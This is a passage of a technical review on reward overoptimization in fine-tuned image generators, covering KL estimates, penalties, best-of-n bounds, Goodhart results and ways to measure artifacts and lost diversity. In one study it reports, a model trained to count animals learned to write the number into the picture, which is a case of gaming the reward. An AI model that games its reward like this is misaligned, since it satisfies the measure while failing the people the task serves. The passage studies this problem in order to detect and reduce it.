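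Fan and colleagues use this sum as DPOK's penalty, in place of the image-level KL.

To estimate the path KL, a researcher generates images with the fine-tuned model and, at every step, also passes the same $x_t$ through the base model to get the second mean. The estimate is the sum averaged over many runs. LoRA doesn't require a second copy of the model, because switching off the added matrices restores the base model. The trajectories must come from the fine-tuned model, since trajectories from the base model would give the divergence in the reverse order. Both means must include any prompt guidance that the sampler normally uses.

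Another estimator is the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for the sampled steps. It has the same average but is much noisier. At a path KL of 20 nats, it typically varies by about 6 nats from run to run.

The result depends on how much noise the sampler adds. Flow-GRPO sets the noise at time $t$ to $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, where $t$ runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished image) and $a$ is usually 0.7. Substituting this into the published formula for one step gives

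$$\frac{\Delta t}{2}\cdot\frac{1-t}{t}\left(\frac{a}{2}+\frac{1}{a}\right)^2 \|v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{base}}\|^2,$$

where $v$ is the network's velocity prediction and $\Delta t$ the length of the step. The factor that contains $a$ is 3.2 at $a = 0.7$ and 101 at $a = 0.1$. The same change in the network's predictions thus gives a path KL about 32 times as large with the quieter sampler. Noise schedules differ between methods. *Flow-Factory* (2026), a software library for training flow models, lists a constant noise level for DanceGRPO, a related method, and *Flow-DPPO* (2026) describes a sampler designed to add less noise than Flow-GRPO's.

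Small differences in velocity also add up over the many numbers in an image. If the two models' velocities differ by 0.01 in each of a compressed image's 65,536 numbers, the step halfway through a 10-step run with $a = 0.7$ adds about 1 nat to the KL divergence.

A "KL" value in a training log may not be the path KL. Flow-GRPO's objective averages the divergence over the denoising steps, so a value of 0.5 in a 10-step run means a path KL of 5 nats. A reader who took 0.5 as the path KL would conclude that the model had stayed closer to the base model than best-of-4, at 0.64 nats. Some code might also average over the 65,536 numbers in the image, which would make the logged value smaller by that factor too.

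For a fine-tuned model, even a correctly summed path KL is only an upper bound on the image-level KL, so it is not comparable with the image-level figure for best-of-n. A model with a path KL of 20 nats may have a lower image-level KL than best-of-n with 1.3 billion images, for which the best-of-n formula gives 20 nats.

### Deterministic samplers

DRaFT and AlignProp normally use DDIM without added noise. As with deterministic guidance, the fine-tuned model's steps then have zero probability under the base model, so the path KL is infinite or undefined even if fine-tuning changes those steps only slightly.

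Reinforcement learning doesn't avoid the problem entirely. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) trains flow models without converting the ODE to an SDE, so it has no ordinary path KL either. *Flow-GRPO* trains with a 10-step stochastic sampler but uses a 40-step deterministic one to show how its images change during training. A path KL from the training log describes the stochastic sampler. The two samplers give the same distribution of images only if the network's predictions remain consistent with a single noising process, which reinforcement learning does not guarantee.

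As the image-level KL is expensive to compute, researchers can use three substitutes:

- They can run the fine-tuned weights with a stochastic sampler and report that sampler's path KL, together with its noise schedule and number of steps.
- They can compare the two networks' noise predictions. For one experiment, Clark and colleagues added the penalty $\beta\|\epsilon_{\text{new}} - \epsilon_{\text{base}}\|^2$, calculated only at the last denoising step. It has no division by the sampler's variance and omits all earlier steps, so its value is not in nats.
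- They can calculate a lower limit on the image-level KL from the gain in reward, as for the other methods. This needs only scores, so it works with any sampler.

| Method | KL term in the objective | How to get the path KL |
|---|---|---|
| DDPO | None | Calculate it separately |
| DPOK | Sum over denoising steps | Use the sum |
| Flow-GRPO | Average over 10 training steps | Multiply by 10 |
| DRaFT | None, or an optional penalty at the last step | Rerun with a stochastic sampler |
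| AlignProp | None | Rerun with a stochastic sampler |

The results tables for DPOK and Flow-GRPO do not give the finished models' divergence in nats. Both methods' penalty weights are public, but they do not determine the divergence.

### When training stops

Without a penalty, no setting in DDPO, DRaFT or AlignProp limits the total KL divergence. Clipping in DDPO only discourages large changes from the model that made the latest batch, and the next batch comes from the updated model. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out that clipping has no effect if every update uses new images, because the probability ratio it clips is always 1. The total divergence therefore depends on when training stops. Black and colleagues chose their stopping points by eye, taking the last saved model before the images began to deteriorate.

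One of their results allows a rough estimate of the divergence. For the prompt "wolf", the mean aesthetic score was 5.95 for the base model and 6.63 for DDPO after it had scored 20,000 images. The base model's standard error was 0.03 over 50 images, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.21. This is well below the 0.35 to 0.5 assumed in the best-of-n calculations, but it covers only one prompt. With this standard deviation, the gain is 3.2 standard deviations. If scores are Gaussian, a gain of that size requires an image-level KL of at least 5.1 nats. Because the standard error is rounded, this minimum could be between about 4 and 7 nats. Best-of-n would need roughly 900 images for the same gain.

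Training can also produce images that selection would never find. In another DDPO experiment, the base model never succeeded with some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", but the trained model improved on them by transferring what it learned from easier prompts. Training can also introduce new defects. When the reward came from a vision-language model that checked the number of animals, the model trained with DDPO learned to write the number into the picture, as in "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Best-of-n can make such an image at most n times as common as it is in the base model's samples.

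The divergence also varies between prompts, including prompts not in the training set. Training with DDPO on prompts about 45 animals also changed the style of images of other animals and household objects. An average over the training prompts can therefore miss large changes on other prompts.

### A penalty is a price

DPOK and Flow-GRPO subtract a multiple of the path KL from the reward. This multiple is α in the notation used for the tilted distribution. Training can keep moving the model as long as another nat of divergence increases the reward by more than α. The resulting divergence depends on the reward. For Gaussian scores, the tilted distribution with α = 0.1 has a divergence of 2 nats if the standard deviation of the scores is 0.2, and 12.5 nats if it is 0.5.

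A penalty provides a loose limit on the path KL. If training has improved the penalized objective, the path KL cannot exceed the gain in reward divided by α. In DPOK's single-prompt experiments, the reward has a weight of 10 and the path KL a weight of 0.01, so α is 0.001. A gain of 0.5 in ImageReward would allow a path KL of up to 500 nats. For training on many prompts, DPOK lowers the KL weight by a factor of 10. ImageReward rose from 0.22 to 0.55 on 104 prompts, which allows up to 3,300 nats. The actual divergence may be far smaller, but the penalty weight is not enough to determine it.

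With weights this low, training usually stops before reaching the optimum, so the divergence also depends on other details of training. To make its updates less erratic, DPOK can add a network that predicts the reward from noisy images. For the prompt "a dog on the moon", adding this network raised the final ImageReward from 0.86 to 1.51.

Flow-GRPO weighs the KL penalty against rewards measured in standard deviations of the group's rewards. A gain of one standard deviation offsets 25 nats at its weight of 0.04 for object placement and text rendering, and 100 nats at its weight of 0.01 for PickScore. If the images for a prompt become more alike, the standard deviation shrinks, so a smaller gain in reward points offsets the same divergence. The penalty may thus weaken just as diversity is disappearing. Liu and colleagues chose the weights to keep the divergence small and nearly constant during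 training, which is closer to setting a ceiling on divergence than choosing a weight in advance. A strict ceiling would require measuring the path KL regularly and stopping training, or raising the weight, when it reaches the limit.

Fan and colleagues tested the DPOK penalty by training with and without it on one prompt, "a green colored rabbit". With the penalty, the model's average ImageReward and aesthetic score over 50 images were both high. Without it, some images had oversaturated colors and unnatural shapes. The test shows that the penalty can help, but it used a single prompt and did not compare the two models at the same path KL. Black and colleagues later trained DDPO, without any penalty, on this prompt and the three others in the main DPOK experiments. It outperformed DPOK's published results after 20,000 images, so an unpenalized model can do well if training stops in time.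 By 25,000 images, the aesthetic score had begun to fall for one prompt, "four wolves in the park".

Researchers disagree about whether a KL penalty does more than early stopping. Black and colleagues cite work on language models that suggests the two may be equivalent in practice. Flow-GRPO provides evidence that they are not. Its models placed objects correctly in 95% of images both with and without the penalty, compared with 63% for the base model. On a separate set of prompts, the held-out ImageReward score was 1.03 with the penalty, 0.44 without it and 0.87 for the base model. The penalized model needed longer training to reach the same accuracy. Raising the pass rate from 63% to 95% requires an average image-level KL of only 0.29 nats, so much of the unpenalized model's change was probably unnecessary for the reward.

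Clark and colleagues found that scaling down the LoRA weights after training worked better than either early stopping or their KL penalty. Their penalty covered only the last denoising step, so the result is weak evidence about penalties on the whole denoising path.

### Bias from the starting noise

DPOK and Flow-GRPO draw the starting noise $x_T$ from the same Gaussian before and after training. This makes the path KL easy to calculate, but it means that the best possible solution is usually not the tilted distribution. For each starting noise, the optimum is

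$$p^*(x_0 \mid x_T) = p_{\text{base}}(x_0 \mid x_T)\, \frac{e^{r(x_0)/\alpha}}{e^{v(x_T)/\alpha}},$$

where $v(x_T)$ is the soft value of that noise. Training can improve the images that come from a given starting noise, but it can't make promising noise more common.

Suppose that in the beach example, half of all starting noises (type A) lead to a sunset 90% of the time, and the other half (type B) do so only 10% of the time. The reward is again 1 for a sunset, and α is 0.91.

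| | Sunset from A | Sunset from B | Share of A | Sunset overall | Path KL (nats) | Image-level KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed starting noise | 96.4% | 25% | 50% | 60.7% | 0.061 | 0.023 |
| Learned starting noise | 96.4% | 25% | 70% | 75% | 0.131 | 0.131 |

The tilted distribution has 75% sunsets, but with fixed starting noise the optimum has 60.7%. With more kinds of image, the bias can also favor one image over another with the same reward, because the two images tend to come from different starting noises.

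*Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (2024), by Uehara and colleagues, removes the bias by learning the distribution of starting noise along with the changes to the denoising steps. The best starting distribution is the original Gaussian reweighted by $e^{v(x_T)/\alpha}$, which raises the share of type A to 70% in the example and restores the tilted distribution. The sampler can then no longer start from ordinary Gaussian noise. *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) treats this approach rigorously.

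*Adjoint Matching* (2024) keeps the Gaussian but uses a "memoryless" noise schedule, which adds so much noise early in the run that the finished image does not depend on $x_T$. Types A and B would then both give 50% sunsets before training and 75% after it. The method takes the gradient of the reward at the finished image and carries it back along the trajectory using the base model. A least-squares loss then trains the network to shift each step in proportion to this gradient. The loss omits some terms of the exact gradient to save computation, but its only stationary point is still the optimal solution.

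The memoryless schedule is harder to use with few steps. For a flow model like the one in Flow-GRPO, it corresponds to $a = \sqrt{2}$, about twice the usual 0.7. Liu and colleagues found no benefit from raising $a$ from 0.7 to 1.0, and raising it further eventually ruined the images and made training fail. According to *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026), the schedule needs smaller steps for accuracy and a cap on the noise near the start, where the noise would otherwise become infinite.

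At the optimum of Adjoint Matching, the path KL equals the image-level KL for the same reason as in best-of-n, so the KLs of the two methods can be compared directly. If training stops early or the steps are too coarse, the path KL is only an upper bound on the image-level KL.

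## Whether equal KL means equal overoptimization

Two methods with the same image-level KL can do different amounts of damage, because KL doesn't measure whether the images that became more likely are good or bad.

### Curves from language models

The idea of plotting damage against KL comes largely from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, who worked with GPT-3 language models. Human ratings are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. This "gold" model labeled pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimized each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and a gold score that starts at zero, the curves that fitted best were

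$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy.

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL at its peak. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

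Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to decline from it. The difference between path KL and image-level KL can't explain this, because the experiment used language models, whose output is the whole sequence of their choices. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods optimize, since some changes to a model increase KL without affecting the reward. The two methods looked more alike when the team plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score.

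These curves come from earlier work on language models, not images, and their exact shape is uncertain even for language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to models trained on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula fit well, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fit about equally well.

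### Equal KL and equal reward, but different images

An invented example shows what KL does not measure. For some prompt, the base model makes a plain image 80% of the time, an attractive one 20% of the time, and a glitch once in 100,000 images. Their rewards are 5.0, 5.5 and 8.1. People would give the plain and attractive images the same scores as the reward does, but would give the glitch a 2.

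| | Plain | Attractive | Glitch | Average reward | Average human rating | KL (nats) | Largest increase in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80% | 20% | 0.001% | 5.10 | 5.10 | 0 | – |
| More attractive images | 20% | 80% | 0.001% | 5.40 | 5.40 | 0.83 | 4 times |
| More glitches | 72% | 18% | 10% | 5.40 | 4.79 | 0.83 | 10,000 times |
| Tilted distribution | 43% | 50% | 7% | 5.47 | 5.03 | 0.83 | 7,200 times |

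The second and third rows have the same KL and the same reward, yet one is better than the base model and the other is worse. KL uses the logarithm of the change in probability, so making glitches 10,000 times as common adds only 9.2 nats per glitch, and only a tenth of the images are glitches.

Best-of-7 comes close to the second row, with 79% attractive images and a KL of 0.81 nats. It can't make any image more than seven times as likely, so at most 7 in 100,000 of its images are glitches. Guidance and training have no such limit, but best-of-n would need more than 10,000 draws to reach the glitch rate in the third row.

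The tilted distribution has the highest reward possible at this KL, but people would rate its images below the base model's. So even a method that solves the KL-regularized objective perfectly can overoptimize.

### Why best-of-n gets worse at large n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use a quantity that does separate the two cases:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right].$$

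This is the average factor by which the method raises the probability of its own images, whereas KL averages the logarithm of that factor. In the example, $C$ is 3.25 for the distribution with more attractive images and about 1,000 for the one with more glitches.

$C$ limits how misleading the reward can be. If $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error of the reward on the base model's images, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average error on the method's images is at most $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is only 0.02 points, so the reward would look almost perfect in an ordinary test. The average error is at most 0.03 points for the distribution with more attractive images and 0.61 points for the one with more glitches. For the distribution with more glitches, the gap between the reward and the human rating equals this limit.

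For best-of-n, Mroueh's bound on the chi-squared divergence implies that $C$ is at most $n^2/(2n-1)$, or about n/2. The possible error therefore grows like the square root of n, while the reward grows much more slowly. The table gives all values in standard deviations of the score. It assumes Gaussian scores, errors that average to zero on the base model's images, and an ε of 0.2.

| n | Gain in reward | Largest possible average error | Guaranteed true gain |
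|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.57 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.14 | 1.2 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 2.26 | 0.6 |
| 1,024 | 3.25 | 4.53 | None |

The tilted distribution does worse on this measure. For Gaussian scores, its $C$ is $e^{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. At 4.55 nats, the KL of best-of-256, its average error could reach 95ε, compared with 11ε for best-of-256.

Huang and colleagues prove a similar result without assuming Gaussian scores. Up to constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of a better distribution $q^*$ by at most

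$$\frac{C^*}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $C^*$ is the value of $C$ for $q^*$. The first term shrinks as n grows, because good outputs are more likely to be among the candidates. The second grows because outputs with overestimated rewards are too. They also construct problems where the loss really does grow like $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. These are worst cases, so best-of-n need not get worse for every reward, but n has to serve as both the computing budget and the only protection against errors.

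Their alternative separates the two jobs. It samples from

$$q(x) = p(x)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r(x) - \lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where β sets the amount of caution and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the exact optimum when the penalty on divergence is chi-squared instead of KL. An image's probability now rises in proportion to its reward above λ, not exponentially, so an extreme score has limited influence. In practice, the algorithm draws n candidates to estimate λ, then goes through candidates one by one and accepts each with a probability proportional to the factor above. Drawing more candidates makes the result more accurate but does not change the target.

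In the glitch example, β = 0.133 gives 80% attractive images and a KL of 0.83 nats, with glitches in about 0.02% of images. The tilted distribution has glitches in 7% of images at the same KL.

The team tested the method on language models. On grade-school math problems with the model Phi-3-Mini and a weak reward model, best-of-n selection from 8,192 answers lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the cautious rule raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n did slightly better, raising accuracy by 13.1% compared with 12.4% for the cautious rule. The comparison gave the cautious rule an advantage because the team chose the best β for it but kept n fixed. The rule needs only samples and scores, so it would work with an image generator too. Choosing β is difficult because the ideal value depends on ε, and finding ε requires knowing what people actually think of the images.

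### Rewards with very large errors

The glitch example depends on a rare but very large error, a score 15 standard deviations above the mean. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the extreme version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$. If the base model's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, a distribution can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL from the base model is arbitrarily close to zero.

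The proof raises the probability of scores above $t$ to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. Suppose $c = 1$ and the original probability was $1/t^3$. For $t = 10$, $100$ and $1{,}000$, the average reward rises by between 1.3 and 1.5 points, while the KL is 0.37, 0.08 and 0.01 nats. As $t$ grows, the high scores become rarer but larger, so the average gain stays about the same while the KL approaches zero.

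If true quality is light-tailed, a small KL keeps quality close to the base model's, so quality does not collapse, but nearly all of the gain in reward is error. The theorem shows only that such distributions exist, and training may not find them.

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. Independence is a strong assumption, though. If a reward is exact for very good and very bad images but erratic for middling ones, the highest scores go almost entirely to middling images, even if the errors are light-tailed and average to zero at every level of quality. The language reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed, so they think dependence of this general kind explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization.

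The extreme result does not carry over directly to images because, as Kim and colleagues point out, the aesthetic score and PickScore are bounded in practice. For a bounded reward, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average can change by at most $6.4\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ points. The same limit applies to human ratings on that scale, so a small enough KL protects quality. But the KL has to be very small, since the limit is 0.64 points at 0.01 nats and 6.4 points at 1 nat.

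A KL penalty protects much better against outputs that the base model would almost never produce than against those that are merely rare. Kwa and colleagues searched for text that a reward model would overrate. If a language model used the best text they found 1% of the time, its KL would be 13.35 nats and its average reward would rise by only 0.026. Producing the one-in-100,000 glitch 1% of the time would give a KL of only 0.06 nats. A KL penalty should therefore be good at preventing patterns that look like noise, and much worse at preventing extra fingers or a repeated background, which the base model already produces occasionally.

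### Mode-seeking and the shared optimum

Two methods with equal KL can also differ in diversity. Suppose the base model makes ten equally common compositions for a prompt, and the scores have the same distribution within each. A model that makes only one of them, but otherwise matches the base model, has a KL of log 10, or 2.3 nats. Best-of-26 has almost the same KL and keeps all ten compositions equally common.

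Kim and colleagues argue that training tends toward this kind of loss. KL-regularized training minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\alpha)$, the divergence of the model's distribution from the tilted one. In this order, the divergence is mode-seeking, meaning that it heavily penalizes producing images the target almost never contains but only lightly penalizes leaving out images the target does contain. If the target has ten equal modes, or clusters of likely images, leaving out nine lowers the KL-regularized reward by α log 10. At α = 0.01, which they used for the aesthetic score, that is 0.023 points.

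They illustrate this with a small diffusion model trained on a mixture of Gaussians, which forms separate clusters of points on a plane. One reward was $-X^2/100 - Y^2$, which favors points near the horizontal axis but leaves several clusters in the tilted distribution. Reinforcement learning and reward backpropagation missed some clusters, and gradient guidance ended with low rewards. DAS, their particle method, covered every cluster and came closest to the target.

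A good argument against blaming the objective for this is that its exact optimum is the tilted distribution, which includes every mode and is also the target of particle sampling. A given reward and base model have only one tilted distribution at each KL. If training and sampling both reached it, they would produce the same distribution of images at equal KL, and so the same overoptimization. Any difference must then come from imperfect optimization or from a restriction such as fixed starting noise.

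Another experiment by Kim and colleagues supports the objection. With the same kind of objective, a network trained from scratch recovered all the clusters when its design included the gradient of the target distribution. A fine-tuned network missed some clusters even with that gradient, and so did a network trained from scratch without it. The objective therefore allows full coverage, but fine-tuning may not achieve it. One likely reason is that a fine-tuned model learns only from images it generates, so once it stops making a composition, it has no examples from which to relearn it.

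Real training runs and particle samplers may be far from the optimum, so for someone comparing them, the objection changes the explanation more than the conclusion.

### How much KL a reward can support

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) removed imperfect optimization from the comparison by calculating the tilted distribution directly instead of training a model to approximate it. They did this on a pool of 8,192 language-model answers for each of 128 prompts, using proxy reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a much larger reward model. For both best-of-n and tilting, the highest true reward grew roughly like $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Because $\log M$ fitted almost as well, the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

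Their theory also limits the useful KL. If true rewards are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond log(1 + 2pM) nats, a larger KL does not raise this limit, because the comparisons contain too little information to identify better outputs.

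PickScore's training set has about 4.3 times as many comparisons as ImageReward's, which raises the limit by at most 1.5 nats. If $p$ were 0.001, a value chosen for illustration, the limits would be 7.1 nats for PickScore and 5.6 for ImageReward, so a KL of 6.5 nats would be within PickScore's limit but beyond ImageReward's. The real limits could be quite different, because the theory assumes that a comparison provides no information about other outputs, whereas image rewards build on networks such as CLIP so that they can generalize to new images.

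## Measuring overoptimization in generated images

Since the KL divergence does not show when images start to get worse, researchers have to measure the damage directly. The same procedure works for selection, steering and training:

1. Fix the prompts and seeds. The prompts should have played no part in training or tuning. For a given prompt, every method, including the base model, starts from the same noise, so lucky noise does not favor one of them.
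2. Log the optimized reward at several settings or saved models, along with any available estimate of the KL divergence.
3. Score the same images with held-out rewards.
4. Measure diversity, both among images for one prompt and across prompts.
5. Ask people to judge a random sample without telling them which method made which image.

Testing a single saved model can mislead, because artifacts can appear and disappear within a few epochs. In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), the artifacts typical of Flow-GRPO appeared for almost every prompt at epoch 830 and were gone five epochs later. Reporting only the best saved model is also risky. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used the language model Gemini to judge five saved models from each training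 run on 1,000 prompts, and kept the best. Their final model, which averages the weights of two models selected this way, beat the base model in 66.0% of comparisons on those prompts and 60.1% on 791 others. They attribute the difference to simpler prompts, but selecting a model and reporting its score on the same prompts also inflates the result a little.

### Held-out rewards and shared errors

In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) plot a held-out reward against the optimized one during training. They take a falling or slowly rising held-out reward as a sign of overoptimization. A fall is good evidence, but a slow rise is weaker because two rewards that measure different things can rise at different speeds without any image getting worse.

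A held-out reward can also overstate improvement if its errors are correlated with those of the optimized reward. Suppose each reward equals true quality plus an error, and quality and both errors are Gaussian with the same variance. If selection raises the optimized reward by 2 points, quality rises by 1 point. A held-out reward with unrelated errors also rises by 1 point, matching the gain in quality. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the held-out reward rises by 1.5 points and overstates the gain by half.

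The errors of different reward models are probably somewhat correlated. According to *Enhancing Reward Models for High quality Image Generation* (2025), preference rewards built on CLIP and on BLIP both score richly detailed images too low. Abdel Magid and colleagues point out that developers use reward models to filter datasets, train generators and evaluate the results, so one bias can affect all three stages.

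Hong and colleagues collected 202 image pairs that directly show a shared error. A reward sensitive to artifacts would score the clean image higher in nearly every pair.

| Reward | Clean image scores higher | Tie | Artifact image scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| UnifiedReward (quality and prompt match) | 86 | 92 | 24 |
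| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| Prompt-matching model | 39 | 149 | 14 |

HPS did no better than chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 60% for its share of correct pairs. DeQA and MANIQA, which are designed to rate image quality, were no better. If training on HPS made bent tennis rackets more common, the aesthetic score would probably not detect it. It is safer to combine different kinds of held-out measures, such as a preference score, an object detector and a vision-language model that answers questions about the image, although automatic judges can err in opposite directions.

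### Diversity and agreement with the prompt

Four measures are common in this literature, and each is blind to some kinds of damage.

| Measure | What it compares | Sensitive to | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS distance | Two images | Differences in layout, texture and color | The same idea repeated in new layouts |
| Truncated CLIP entropy | A set of images | Variety of content | Loss of variety in style |
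| CLIPScore | An image and its prompt | Missing subjects | Loss of diversity, structural artifacts |
| ImageReward | An image and its prompt | Poor match, some artifacts | Loss of diversity, excess detail |

LPIPS passes two images through a vision network and measures how much the network's activations differ, as *SwiftExplorer* (2026) explains. The average LPIPS distance between images generated from one prompt falls when the generator keeps making the same picture. Random grain can raise this average, so noisy artifacts may hide a loss of variety. *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through $f$-divergence Minimization* (2024) includes image entropy among its diversity measures, but entropy is even less suitable than LPIPS because it describes the complexity of a single image and increases with noise.

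Truncated CLIP entropy measures how widely a set of images spreads out in CLIP's representation:

$$\mathrm{TCE}_K = \frac{K}{2}\log(2\pi e) + \frac12\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\lambda_k,$$

where $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K$ are the variances in the K directions of greatest spread. The set must contain more than K images. With K = 20, halving the spread in every direction lowers the value by 13.9. *SwiftExplorer* leaves out the first term, which makes its values 28.4 lower at K = 20, so numbers from different papers may not be comparable.

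*Measuring Diversity in Co-creative Image Generation* (Ibarrola and Grace, 2024) tested truncated CLIP entropy on images of five subjects, such as a canoe and a pigeon. One set put the subject in absurd places, and another kept the place fixed and varied the artistic style. Truncated CLIP entropy was clearly higher for the absurd places, while a version based on Inception, a network trained to classify images, rated the two sets about equally. The CLIP version therefore gives content more weight than style, which is a disadvantage when the main worry is that every image will have the same style.

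CLIPScore is the similarity between CLIP's representations of the image and the prompt, so it can miss anatomical errors and a lack of diversity across images. For example, a rabbit with five legs still matches the prompt "a rabbit", and so do 50 copies of the same rabbit.

A model can also keep varied poses for each prompt while adding the same sunset to all of them. To detect this, one can take one image per prompt, measure the diversity of the whole set and compare it with the base model's value on the same prompts. Without that comparison, variety from the prompts can be mistaken for variety from the model. *Scendi Score* (2024) separates these two sources of variety mathematically.

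### Visible signs

Published reports describe signs of overoptimization that recur with particular rewards and methods. A person checking images can look for these signs, which average scores do not identify.

Several papers on methods that use reward gradients report high-frequency detail, a fine, sharp texture that looks like grain. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) reports it in Stable Diffusion 2 after training on ImageReward with DRaFT and with ReFL, the backpropagation method from the *ImageReward* paper. In *FAIL* (2026), following the gradient of HPSv3 produced similar artifacts and oversaturated color.

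Training on aesthetic and preference rewards typically makes images uniform in style. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that images from models trained on the aesthetic score with AlignProp and DDPO converged on similar styles, backgrounds and sunlight. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports recurring styles, colors and templates under preference rewards. Under GenEval, which rewards correct objects, backgrounds became simpler or disappeared, sometimes very early in training.

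Overoptimization looks different when the reward is for readable text. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *GDRO* that Flow-GRPO learned to make the lettering very large and the rest of the image unnatural.

Training on a reward can shift the style of images toward photorealism or toward animation. Ban and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.2 on a preference reward combined with checks of the prompt's requirements. They audited 205 failures and repeatedly found unrequested garbled text and photorealism where the prompt requested another style. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) found that late in training with a fast version of Flow-GRPO, images drifted toward animation and included people the prompt had not mentioned. In *GRPO-Guard* (2025), DanceGRPO produced horizontal and vertical stripes.

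Garbled text is visible in a single image, but drift toward photorealism is harder to judge without the base model's image for the same prompt. People who label images for drift therefore need to see both images. Ban and colleagues' drift detector likewise compares the two, while their detector for garbled text examines only one.

### The Janus-Pro experiments and ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues compared rewards within one training setup, so differences in the generator or training method can't explain their results. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps, and they tracked eight automatic measures throughout.

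Each reward mainly improved measures of its own kind. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered agreement with the prompt, and the scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or the prompt-matching model raised the detector and prompt-matching scores but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA. The images also became simpler scenes built around one object. PickScore did not rise consistently under any reward. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, moderate gains, but the colors remained oversaturated.

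Because artifacts appeared under every reward, the team built an artifact detector, ArtifactReward, from about 200 labeled images. It asks a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether the image contains artifacts and uses the probability of "no" as the score. The model's weights stay fixed while an automatic procedure revises the wording of the question. Each round, the procedure collects images that the model misjudges with the current question, analyzes the mistakes, writes new versions and keeps the best. The final question includes instructions to look for irregular lighting, odd placement and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate surrealism.

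ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, equal in two and lower in 39. If the pairs include images used to tune the question, this result overstates its accuracy. The stronger test was to add ArtifactReward to each training reward and rate the resulting images on WISE, a benchmark that uses GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the realism scores for a small and a large version of Janus-Pro.

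| Training reward | Small model | Small, with ArtifactReward | Large model | Large, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Object detector | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| Prompt-matching model | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and detector | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |
| Four rewards combined | 0.495 | 0.558 | 0.593 | 0.645 |

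Adding ArtifactReward improved realism in every case. HPS alone had raised realism in the small model but lowered it in the large one, perhaps because the large model's images were more realistic to begin with. But when the small model trained on HPS, adding ArtifactReward also lowered the WISE aesthetic score from 0.612 to 0.547, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated color. All these figures are averages from automatic judges and do not show how many images had artifacts before or after the change.

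### Comparisons by people

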